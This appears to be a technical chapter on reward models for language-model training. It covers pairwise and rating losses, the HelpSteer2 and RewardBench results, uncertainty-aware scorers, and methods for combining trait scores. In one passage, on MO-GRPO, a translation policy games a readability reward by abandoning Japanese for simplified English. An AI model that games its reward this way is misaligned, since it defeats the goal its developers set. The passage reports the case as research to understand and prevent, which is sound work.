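| 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 4.018 | 3.940 |
| −3 | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 |

A loss's slope matters more than its value, because the slope determines how hard training pushes the two scores apart. At a gap of 1, the margin and scaled losses push about equally hard (0.88 and 0.81, against 0.27 for the regular loss). At a gap of 3, where the order is already clear, the margin loss still pushes at 0.50 and the scaled loss at only 0.14. At a gap of −3, where the order is badly wrong, the margin loss pushes at 1.00, its maximum for any pair, and the scaled loss at 2.86. The scaled loss therefore concentrates training on bad mistakes, while the margin loss directs much of it to pairs that the scorer already ranks correctly.

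Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin loss can lead the scorer away from correct predictions. Widening the gap between two answers more than necessary could disturb the scores of other answers, although within a single pair all three losses always widen the gap in the chosen answer's favour. They also expect the scaled loss to cope better with rater errors, because raters are more likely to get a slight preference wrong than a strong one, and this loss gives slight preferences less weight.

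### What each format records

Comparisons do not fix the absolute level of the scores, as the example with 13 and 12 shows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises judging such a scorer by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effect on the models it trains, rather than treating its raw scores as absolute measures. The best scorer in HelpSteer2-Preference scored benchmark answers between −33.5 and 2.65, and an answer that scored −15 was about equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

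Ratings leave out small differences. Two answers can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though one is better. Slightly more than a quarter of HelpSteer2 pairs tie on helpfulness, and raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of those ties. So for about an eighth of all pairs, the comparison contains information that the helpfulness rating lacks.

However, some of that information may come from the instructions. Raters could not call two valid answers equally good, and the guidelines told them to choose the shorter one if everything else was equal. A consistent preference within a tied pair could therefore reflect that rule. Wang and colleagues wanted the forced choice to make raters look harder at small differences, and it probably did, but the 45.5 per cent figure does not show how much each effect contributed.

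Elsewhere the two formats mostly agree. The strength of the preference correlates at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, partly because raters scored both answers before comparing them. Comparisons are also no less noisy than ratings. Raters' agreement on the raw preferences, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.489, close to the first-round figure for helpfulness ratings. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues filtered the preferences much as they had filtered the ratings, and also dropped the 22 per cent of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero.

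Raters also had to explain their choices in writing, which is not required for ordinary comparison data. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify these explanations by topic. Helpfulness came up in 77.5 per cent of them and correctness in 61.4 per cent, but friendliness in only 1.4 per cent and empathy in 0.5 per cent. The researchers credit their guidelines, which put following instructions first and correctness second, for keeping raters focused on substance. A scorer trained on these comparisons would learn almost nothing about friendliness or empathy, whichever loss it used.

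### The matched comparison

Before this dataset, no public data allowed a fair test of the two formats, because researchers had collected ratings and comparisons on different prompts and answers. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer on judgements of the same answers, starting from the same model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The test was still not perfectly matched, because the regression scorers went through the ratings twice, while the Bradley-Terry scorers went through the 6,766 training pairs left after filtering only once. A second pass made the Bradley-Terry scorers overfit.

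RewardBench, the benchmark used to test the scorers, has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A scorer passes a task if it gives the better answer the higher score. Its overall result is the average of its results in four categories: chat, hard chat (where both answers are good), safety, and reasoning.

| How the scorer was trained | Overall | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|
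| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, regular | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then regular Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |
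| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 85.7 |

Extrapolation moves the network's weights further in the direction they changed between the regression stage and the Bradley-Terry stage. It requires no more training, only a search for the best distance.

Sampling error on each overall score is roughly half a point, so the best pure regression scorer (93.0) and the best pure Bradley-Terry scorer (92.7) are about equal. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses everything the raters recorded. The scaled loss, which uses the strength of preference, beat the regular loss by 1.2 points. The margin loss uses the same information but did no better than the regular loss, so how a loss uses the information also matters.

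The four extra attributes did not improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench itself to choose the weights for combining the five outputs, which gave the five-output scorer an advantage. They tried every combination of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million in all, and the best was still 0.6 points below the scorer that predicted helpfulness alone. The extra outputs do make the scores easier to interpret, since a developer can see, for example, that an answer scored high on verbosity and low on complexity.

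This result weakens an argument in the original HelpSteer2 paper, where Wang and colleagues credited part of their scorer's success to its separate verbosity output. They thought this output would help the scorer tell length apart from quality. The argument might still hold for traits that overlap less. Helpfulness and correctness were nearly the same signal in these ratings, and RewardBench tests only whether a scorer picks the better answer overall, not how accurately it predicts each trait.

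Combining the formats helped, although the size of the gain is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues converted the helpfulness ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage, the scorer reached 92.9 on RewardBench, no better than regression alone. Real comparisons raised the score to 93.7, which suggests that they contain information the ratings lack. But 42 prompts in the training data overlapped with RewardBench, and without them the score was 93.3. Each reported score also comes from the saved version of the scorer that did best on the benchmark, which inflates all the scores.

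The order of the two stages mattered. Bradley-Terry training followed by regression gave only 92.2. Wang and colleagues suspect that Bradley-Terry training leaves outputs far outside the range from 0 to 4, so the squared error is enormous when regression begins. In the successful order, Bradley-Terry training comes second and destroys the rating scale learned during regression. A developer who wants both accurate rankings and absolute scores therefore has to keep two scorers or train one network with separate outputs for ratings and comparisons.

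Wang and colleagues also trained a scorer to read both answers and write out which was better and why. It reached 88.1, while a version trained to give only the verdict reached 90.0, so the explanations did not help. Judging two answers at once may be harder than scoring each alone.

### RewardBench and its successor

By late 2024, the best scorers were passing well over 90 per cent of RewardBench tasks, and the benchmark's weaknesses were becoming clear. GPT-4 had picked some of the answers that RewardBench labelled as better. Wang and colleagues found that a rival scorer, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, beat theirs by 11 to 19 points on the hard-chat subsets labelled by GPT-4, but by no more than about 2 points on the subsets labelled by people. The rival's training data included GPT-4 judgements. More seriously, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top scorers,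 higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training a policy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement with 1,865 prompts. About 70 per cent are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In most domains, the scorer has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing earns 25 per cent instead of 50. Scores fell by about 20 points on average. The six domains are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties, and none of them tests kindness or warmth.

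The ties domain uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A scorer should put every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. In training, a scorer that happens to score "red" above "green" trains the policy to say "red". Malik and colleagues did not test ratings against comparisons on matched data, so their work does not show whether forced comparisons cause such arbitrary preferences, as they plausibly may.

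Their leaderboard gives only loose evidence on whether predicting traits helps. Of two scorers built on trait ratings, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7 and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 73.9, compared with 75.8 and 73.1 for Skywork scorers of the same size and model family. Both differences are smaller than the likely sampling error of about a point, and the scorers also differ in their training data. A newer Skywork scorer with only 8 billion parameters had the top score in the published table, 84.1, so other choices made a much larger difference than predicting traits did.

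Malik and colleagues also tested whether a scorer's benchmark score predicts how well it works in use. They used each of 113 scorers to select the best of 16 answers to tasks in mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. The scorers' average results on these tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. They then trained policies against 17 scorers using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Very weak scorers produced poor policies, but scorers between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones.

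The scorer's similarity to the policy mattered more. The policy did much worse when the scorer came from a different line of models or had learned from a different distribution of prompts, even if the scorer ranked near the top. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a leading scorer's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the scorer. Their results also make the one- and two-point differences in the matched comparison look less important for training a policy.

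### Predicting a spread as well as a score

If a scorer outputs only an average rating, we can't tell whether readers would disagree or whether the scorer has any basis for its prediction. Statisticians call uncertainty from reader disagreement aleatoric and uncertainty from the scorer's limited knowledge epistemic. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, gave the scorer two outputs for each trait, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which together describe a bell curve over possible ratings. They trained one version by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed ratings as probable as possible. For one trait, the loss is, up to a constant:

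$$\mathcal{L}=\log s+\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2s^2}$$

Suppose the rating is 4 and the predicted mean is 3. The loss is 1.31 if s is 0.5, 0.50 if s is 1, and 0.82 if s is 2. The loss is lowest when s, the predicted uncertainty, roughly matches the size of the scorer's errors.

Another version drew a random score from the bell curve and applied squared error. The expected loss is then (μ − a)² + s², which always falls as s shrinks, so training drives the spread towards zero. Lou and colleagues found that it fell to around 0.01. Starting from a Skywork scorer, this version still reached 92.9 on RewardBench, compared with 91.7 for maximum likelihood and 92.0 for ordinary regression. Lou and colleagues suggest that the random draws made the scorer more robust. Maximum likelihood gave a more meaningful spread but ranked answers less accurately, so a developer has to decide whether the extra information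 is worth the lower accuracy.

Lou and colleagues found that taking their scorer's uncertainty into account helped when they trained policies on its judgements. In one experiment, a policy wrote several answers to each of 8,000 prompts, the scorer ranked them, and the policy was trained on the resulting pairs. Training on all the pairs made the policy worse. Training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty produced a better policy than using a scorer that closely matched the starting model. In a second experiment, with PPO, the trained policy beat the starting model in 60.2 per cent of comparisons when uncertainty had no effect on the reward, and did better when uncertain answers were penalised. If the limit on uncertainty was too strict, too few acceptable answers remained to learn from. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so the gains are not simply a result of the scorer rating its own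 choices highly.

Dorka's quantile reward model makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For each of 19 attributes, it predicts 19 quantiles, from the value that only 5 per cent of ratings should fall below up to the value that 95 per cent should fall below. The loss for a quantile τ treats errors in the two directions differently:

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau=\begin{cases}\tau\,(a-q) & \text{if } a\ge q\\(1-\tau)\,(q-a) & \text{if } a<q\end{cases}$$

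For the 5 per cent quantile, a prediction that is one point too high adds 0.95 to the loss, and one that is one point too low adds 0.05, so training moves the prediction towards the bottom of the range. All the quantiles together can show two peaks, as with the reply that half of readers find kind and half find patronising. On RewardBench, the model scored 91.2, against 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar scorer that predicts one value per attribute. That difference is too small to recommend quantiles for accuracy alone.

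The distribution lets a developer penalise answers that some people would hate. Dorka replaces the average reward with the average of −exp(−λr), where a larger λ gives low rewards more influence. With λ = 2, an answer that everyone rates 0.5 gets −0.37, while one that half rate 0 and half rate 1 gets −0.57, although both average 0.5. The policy therefore learns to prefer the first answer. In his experiment, a policy trained this way had higher rewards at the low quantiles than one trained on the average, and about the same average reward. But he measured both with the scorer used to train them, so it is unclear whether people would have seen fewer bad answers.

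Neither method necessarily measures disagreement between people. A scorer trained on HelpSteer2's cleaned and averaged ratings can learn which answers are hard to predict, but the cleaning removed most of the evidence about which answers readers disagree on. Dorka suggests training on the raw, conflicting labels as a next step, and a kindness score would need those labels.

### Filtering data, training a policy and human review

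Regression suits data filtering because its scores have a fixed meaning. A developer can discard every answer that scores below 3 for correctness, whatever the prompt. With a Bradley-Terry scorer, she can only keep the best of several answers to the same prompt, even if all of them are bad. With either kind of scorer, scoring an answer takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a scorer that writes explanations may have to generate hundreds.

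For training a policy, Wang and colleagues recommend Bradley-Terry scorers as the most accurate and regression scorers as a close second. The shifting scale does no harm in theory, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the best policy. In practice, the effect depends on the algorithm. Their version of REINFORCE samples four answers per prompt and subtracts from each answer's score the average score of the other three, which removes the shift exactly. PPO has to learn what score to expect for each prompt, including the shift.

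Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model with REINFORCE and with PPO against their best scorer. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the score rose from 55.7 to 85.0 with REINFORCE but only to 58.6 with PPO. They attribute the gap to errors in PPO's learned expectations. The choice of algorithm affected the Arena Hard score far more than the choice of format affected the RewardBench score. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy against a matched regression scorer, so their preference for Bradley-Terry in this role is based mainly on benchmark accuracy.

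Some direct evidence supports collecting real comparisons. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on pairs without a separate scorer. The policy scored 52.8 on Arena Hard when trained on real comparisons and 47.7 when trained on pairs derived from the ratings. Both scores are below the starting model's 55.7, but the policy trained on real comparisons beat the starting model on two other tests.

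For human review, Wang and colleagues favour the scorer that writes explanations, because a reviewer can check its reasons against the answer. This scorer is less accurate, so she should treat its reasons as points to check. Trait scores are quicker to read and can direct her attention, for instance to an answer with high supportiveness and low correctness. A predicted spread can help her choose which answers to read first. On 2,000 held-out prompts, Lou and colleagues found that their scorer ranked answers more accurately when its uncertainty was low, so the uncertain answers are likely to be the most useful to review.

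## Combining the trait scores into one reward

The usual way to turn several trait scores into the single number that the training loop needs is a weighted sum, which multiplies each trait score s by its trait weight w and adds the results:

$$R=\sum_k w_k s_k$$

### Weights as exchange rates

The weights affect the ranking of answers only through their ratios. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged, but it halves the KL penalty relative to the reward. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth, gaining one point of accuracy makes up for losing 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, points of warmth.

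In the example of the gambler who lost his rent, the correct but curt reply (answer A) scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.25 for warmth on a scale from 0 to 1. Answer B comforts him and admits that the spins are random, but adds that black can't go on much longer, so it scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for warmth. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth, A gets 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775 and B gets 0.575. With equal weights they tie at 0.625, and B scores higher if warmth has more weight than accuracy.

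In a weighted sum, the same increase in a trait's score adds the same reward anywhere on the scale. Raising warmth from 0 to 0.1 adds as much as raising it from 0.9 to 1.0, although the first step might turn a contemptuous reply into a civil one and few users would notice the second. For the same reason, a surplus of one trait can offset a complete failure on another.

In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained policies on a weighted sum that they called a goodness score:

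$$R=0.65\,\text{helpfulness}+0.8\,\text{correctness}+0.45\,\text{coherence}$$

Here one point of correctness counts as much as 1.2 points of helpfulness or 1.8 points of coherence. The team found these weights by searching for the ones that best separated the better answer from the worse one on RewardBench prompts, not by judging how much coherence ought to matter. Such a search doesn't determine how much a trait like kindness should count. The team's search also produced weights of 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity, which the training formula leaves out. For a larger scorer trained on the same ratings, the search gave helpfulness a weight of only 0.3 and correctness 0.74. A change that large isn't surprising, because helpfulness and correctness nearly coincide in these ratings, so weight can move from one to the other without changing many rankings.

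Giving correctness the largest weight did not guarantee a more truthful policy either. When Wang and colleagues used the formula as the reward for PPO, the policy's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell true statements from false ones, fell from 0.603 to 0.563. They suspect that the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the test's format. When they used the same formula to pick the best and worst of ten answers for direct preference optimisation, the score barely changed (0.632 to 0.633).

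### Effective weight

A trait can influence the ranking only to the extent that answers differ on it. If two answers differ by a gap g on some trait, the trait contributes w × g to the difference between their rewards, and the typical gap is proportional to the trait's standard deviation σ. The product wσ is therefore a better first estimate of a trait's influence than w alone. For the HelpSteer2 formula and the human ratings, it looks like this:

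| Trait | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

By weight alone, correctness counts 1.8 times as much as coherence. After allowing for spread, it counts 3.5 times as much.

The correlation between helpfulness and correctness widens the gap, because the two scores rise and fall together and their contributions almost add up in full. Their weighted sum has a standard deviation of 1.81, compared with 1.31 for two unrelated traits with the same weights and spreads. The formula therefore behaves like one heavy trait with an effective weight of 1.81 and one light trait with an effective weight of 0.29, a ratio of about six to one.

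Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a formula that puts weight, spread and correlation together. They measure a trait's influence by how closely its score correlates with the total reward. With the weights written out, the correlation is

$$\text{influence}_k=\frac{w_k\sigma_k+\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\sigma_j\rho_{jk}}{\sigma_R}$$

where ρ is the correlation between two traits and σ_R is the standard deviation of the total. HelpSteer2 reports how each trait correlates with helpfulness but not how correctness correlates with coherence. If we assume 0.5, about the same as for helpfulness and coherence, the formula gives 0.97 for helpfulness, 0.98 for correctness and 0.61 for coherence. Coherence owes most of its 0.61 to the company it keeps, since with a weight of zero it would still correlate with the total at 0.51. The reward with coherence and the reward without it correlate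 at 0.99, so the team could have dropped the term and trained on nearly the same signal.

These figures pool the ratings from all prompts, but in training an answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt. If every answer the policy samples for an easy question is correct, the weight of 0.8 on correctness has no effect, and the ranking depends on whatever else varies. On a hard question, correctness may determine the whole ranking. The pooled spread could also be misleading about the average prompt, because the two answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt always came from different sources, ranging from small models to human writers, and answers from a single policy are usually more alike.

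A scorer's predictions also vary less than the ratings it learned from, especially on traits it predicts poorly, so a developer needs to measure the spread of the scorer's outputs. She can sample a dozen answers to each of a few hundred prompts, score them, and calculate how closely each trait's score tracks the total among answers to the same prompt. If warmth has a weight of 0.3 but hardly varies between the policy's answers, it will have little effect on training.

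### What normalising does to the weights

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes the spread within a prompt explicit. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Every answer in the group has the same divisor, so the division changes the size of the update for that prompt but keeps the relative weights of the traits within the group (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026, *CorrGRPO*). It doesn't correct for unequal spreads. If two unrelated traits have equal weights but standard deviations of 1 and 5, the formula above gives them influences of 0.20 and 0.98.

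Ichihara and colleagues found an extreme case of this in machine translation. They trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, using the sum of a translation-accuracy score and a readability score that favours easy Japanese words. Readability varied more between answers than accuracy did, and training with GRPO raised it while lowering accuracy. One model eventually stopped writing Japanese and, when given a sentence about technology, produced a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. An LLM judge preferred this model's output to the starting model's in only 35.6 per cent of comparisons.

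They fixed this by normalising each trait separately within the group before adding the traits together, so that each has the same spread. With this change, the same model kept its accuracy, improved slightly in readability, and won 68.8 per cent of comparisons with the starting model. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a similar problem with two very different rewards, one for agreement among a model's answers and one for the model's certainty. Adding them together before normalising let certainty dominate the updates by roughly a factor of ten, purely because of its numerical scale.

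*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same remedy for a different reason. Suppose the policy writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. The second answer is better on one trait if the totals are 0 and 1, and on both if they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the spread removes the size of the lead. GDPO normalises each trait before adding them, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. It then rescales all the advantages in the training batch by a common factor, which leaves their ratios unchanged.

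The paper also claims that GDPO does better when three answers have equal totals but two score only on the first trait and one only on the second. This example doesn't support the claim if the traits have equal weights, because the normalised scores for one trait are the exact negatives of those for the other. They cancel, so GDPO also gives every answer an advantage of zero.

Normalising each trait separately can also undo the trade-off that the developer chose. Suppose one answer scores 0.95 for accuracy and 0.20 for warmth, and another scores 0.90 and 0.80. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals are 0.725 and 0.870, so the second answer wins because it is much warmer and only slightly less accurate. Normalising each trait within this pair turns both gaps into the same distance, from −0.71 to 0.71, so the weights now apply to which answer scored higher on each trait, regardless of by how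 much. The first answer's advantage becomes 0.7 × 0.71 − 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.28 and the second's becomes −0.28, so training now favours the colder answer.

This is a fault if the size of a gap on the original scale is meaningful. If a scorer gives nearly all its scores between 0.90 and 0.95, a gap of 0.05 may be large, and rescaling is sensible. If the scores predict ratings with a written description for each point, the developer had reasons for treating 0.05 as small. An alternative is to divide each trait's score by a constant measured once over many prompts, which makes the traits comparable without magnifying a narrow gap on one prompt. The robot-learning paper *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) avoids normalising rewards separately for the same reason, and uses one common divisor that preserves the ratios between them.

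A narrow spread may also be mostly noise. If four replies are equally warm and their scores differ by a random hundredth of a point, dividing by that spread turns the noise into a full-sized training signal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains how this can happen with a single reward, and reports that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry style scorer. *DVAO* (2026) gives a trait more weight when it varies more within the group, treating high variance as a sign of a stronger signal, which is nearly the opposite of what MO-GRPO and GDPO do. In the translation experiment, the trait that varied most was the one that ruined the policy, so it isn't safe to weight traits by variance alone.

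### How much the choice of normalisation matters

Liu and colleagues report that GDPO beat GRPO in tasks involving tool use, mathematics and coding. In the tool-use task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO over five training runs. It used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. The correctness reward in this task ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so part of GDPO's gain may come from giving format more effective weight. A developer could also do this by raising the trait weight for format. When the researchers removed the division by the spread, the model never learned the format.

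The results in mathematics are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the smallest model's accuracy was 29.8 per cent before training, 29.4 per cent after training with GDPO and 23.1 per cent after training with GRPO. Training did shorten the model's answers, and GDPO cut the share that exceeded the length limit from 91.5 to 6.5 per cent. For larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few benchmarks.

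Hu and colleagues later compared the methods on coding with seven rewards and found that GDPO and GRPO performed about equally at three of four model sizes. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the average pass rate over four benchmarks was 47.3 per cent with GRPO, 48.9 with GDPO and 51.5 with their method, CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO keeps the ordinary weighted sum but replaces the divisor with the square root of the sum of all the correlations between traits, counting each trait's correlation with itself as 1. The divisor is 1.41 for two uncorrelated traits and 2 for two identical ones. Updates are therefore smaller on prompts where the traits repeat each other, whatever the scale of either trait.

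With all of these methods, changing a trait's weight does not reliably change the model's behavior in proportion. Liu and colleagues held the weight on mathematical correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on keeping answers short from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two cuts changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since a model can learn to write short answers much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. Early in training, the model can gain reward most easily by shortening its answers, even when length has half the weight of correctness.

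Effective weights also change during training. Once every answer in a group meets the length limit, the length scores have no spread, so they have no influence until some answer breaks the limit again. *SAW* (2026) shows that in a tool-use task with equal weights, correctness levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. Measurements of spread taken only before training therefore soon go out of date.

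Making one reward conditional on another worked better than lowering its weight. When Liu and colleagues counted brevity only for correct answers, accuracy on AIME with GDPO rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With this condition in place, changing the weight had steadier effects. In the gambler example, if warmth counted only when accuracy was at least 0.8, answer A would keep its 0.775 and answer B would fall to 0.35. This is close to setting a minimum accuracy, except that B still gets some reward for the part it got right.

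### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights also don't account for what the user asked. Someone filling in a tax form needs accuracy above all, while someone whose dog died this morning may need very little information. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that chooses the weights separately for each prompt.

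ArmoRM starts from a Bradley-Terry scorer with 8 billion parameters. The researchers freeze it and replace its single output with a linear layer, trained on eight datasets to predict ratings for 19 traits. They then train a small gating network that takes the scorer's internal representation of the prompt and produces 19 nonnegative weights that sum to one. The gating network learns the weights from ten datasets of pairwise choices, without labels for the right weights. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts the weights so that the combined score agrees with the choices.

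Suppose the gating network assigns weights of 0.9 to accuracy and 0.1 to warmth for the tax question. An answer with A's scores then gets a reward of 0.925, and one with B's scores gets 0.525. If the weights for the message about the dog are 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for warmth, the same scores give 0.55 and 0.65, so the warmer answer scores higher. Because the gating network takes only the prompt as input, the policy can't shift the weights in its favour by changing how it writes. If the weights also depended on the answer, an effusive reply might increase the weight on warmth.

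The researchers had to deal with length separately. Most of the 19 trait scores rose with verbosity, so any mixture with positive weights would have favoured long answers. They therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score v from each trait score:

$$s_k'=s_k-\lambda_k v$$

ArmoRM sets each λ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. It uses rank correlation, but the calculation is easier to see with ordinary (Pearson) correlation, where λ is the correlation times the trait's standard deviation divided by verbosity's. If helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1.0, verbosity has one of 0.8, and they correlate at 0.4, then λ is 0.4 × 1.0/0.8 = 0.5. A long answer with 3.5 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity drops to 3.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.0. A shorter one with 3.2 and 2 drops to 3.2 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.2, so it now scores higher than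 the long answer.

This correction assumes that longer answers are no better on average. Some of the correlation with length could reflect real quality, since an answer that covers everything the user asked for is often longer, and the correction removes that part along with the bias. It also works only on average. A policy trained on prompts unlike those in UltraFeedback could receive scores that still reward length or that penalize it too heavily.

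On RewardBench, including an optional set of older test data, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry scorer it started from and 89.3 for the HelpSteer2 scorer with 340 billion parameters. Most of the gain over its starting point came from hard chat (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), while the easy chat score fell slightly. This is a strong result for its size. However, ArmoRM adds trait ratings, prompt-dependent weights, the length correction and more training data all at once, and the main results don't include a version with fixed weights, so they don't show how much the gating contributed.

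Wang and colleagues argue that their design makes a scorer easier to inspect, because a person can see which traits produced a score. That is true for any one answer, but checking how the scorer trades kindness against accuracy in general is harder than with a fixed formula, because the weights differ for every prompt. A reviewer would have to collect the weights for many prompts, including unusual ones, and look for cases where an important trait such as safety has almost no weight.

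### Harmonic means

Another option is to keep the traits equally important but penalise imbalance. The harmonic mean of n scores divides n by the sum of their reciprocals:

$$H=\frac{n}{\frac{1}{s_1}+\frac{1}{s_2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{s_n}}$$

The lowest score has the most influence on the harmonic mean, because a small score has a large reciprocal. Answer A gets 2/(1/1.0 + 1/0.25) = 0.40, and answer B gets 2/(1/0.5 + 1/0.75) = 0.60. The table compares the harmonic mean with three other rules.

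| Rule | Answer A (accuracy 1.0, warmth 0.25) | Answer B (accuracy 0.5, warmth 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.775 | 0.575 |
| Ordinary average | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Square root of the product | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The harmonic mean also has an exchange rate, but the rate changes with the scores. For two traits, a small gain in accuracy raises the mean (warmth/accuracy)² times as much as an equal gain in warmth. At answer A this ratio is 1/16, so warmth counts sixteen times as much as accuracy. At answer B it is 2.25, so accuracy counts more. If a policy that writes answers like A cut accuracy from 1.0 to 0.6 and raised warmth from 0.25 to 0.5, its harmonic mean would rise from 0.40 to 0.55, even though this is the wrong change for a gambler about to bet again. Under the 0.7/0.3 sum, the same change would lower the reward from 0.775 to 0.57.

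The rule also requires scores with a meaningful zero. If a scorer adds ten points to everything, as a Bradley-Terry scorer may, answers A and B get harmonic means of 10.61 and 10.62, and the penalty for imbalance almost disappears. If a trait's lowest rating is zero, any answer with that rating gets a harmonic mean of zero whatever its other scores are, because the reciprocal of zero is infinite. A policy whose early answers all fail on one trait then gets no reward for improving on another. Mapping the lowest rating to a small positive number avoids this, but the choice of number affects how severe the penalty is.

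Wang and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for PERM's three empathy scores so that one low score would substantially reduce the reward. They then subtract a penalty based on the bystander score b:

$$R=H-0.5\,(1-b)$$

All the scores run from 0 to 1. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 examples, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On EQ-Bench3, the model's overall result rose from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100. Training the same model against a general-purpose reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, raised the result to 62.3, and fine-tuning the model on human-written empathetic replies lowered the result to 38.2.

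LLM judges produced those figures, so a study with 68 people provides a useful check. On conversations of the kind used in training, participants found PERM's replies more empathetic than the starting model's in 62.5 per cent of comparisons. They chose PERM's replies over those of the policy trained with the general-purpose reward model in 50.0 per cent of comparisons on those conversations and 66.7 per cent on EQ-Bench3. The margins of error are about ten percentage points. People's judgements support the improvement over the starting model, but the benefit over the general-purpose reward model seems to depend on the type of conversation.

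The bystander penalty raised the model's overall score from 64.9 to 66.6 and improved the practical side of emotional intelligence, but it lowered the warmth score from 13.1 to 12.7 out of 20. The penalty is also the only part of the reward that covers factual accuracy, which is one item in the bystander's criteria. The harmonic mean therefore doesn't protect accuracy in PERM, because it balances only the three traits of manner, and accuracy enters through an ordinary sum. An answer with perfect empathy scores and the worst possible bystander score gets 0.5, the same as an answer with middling empathy and no faults.

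PereGRM, the extension by Zheng and colleagues in which the judge writes criteria for each user, keeps both the harmonic mean and the penalty. The researchers tested it on users whose personality types were absent from the training data and scored the replies from 1 to 5:

| Method | Average score, judge used in training | Average score, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.64 | 2.82 |
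| PERM | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| RLPA | 4.19 | 3.28 |
| PereGRM | 4.34 | 3.32 |
| PereGRM, averaging eight evaluations | 4.44 | 3.38 |

RLPA is a competing method that rewards replies for fitting the user's preferences. The second judge is the fairer test because the policy was not trained against it. Under that judge, the three trained methods score within 0.1 of each other when PereGRM uses one evaluation. The gain over the starting model looks reliable, but the gain over RLPA is small enough that another training run might change it.

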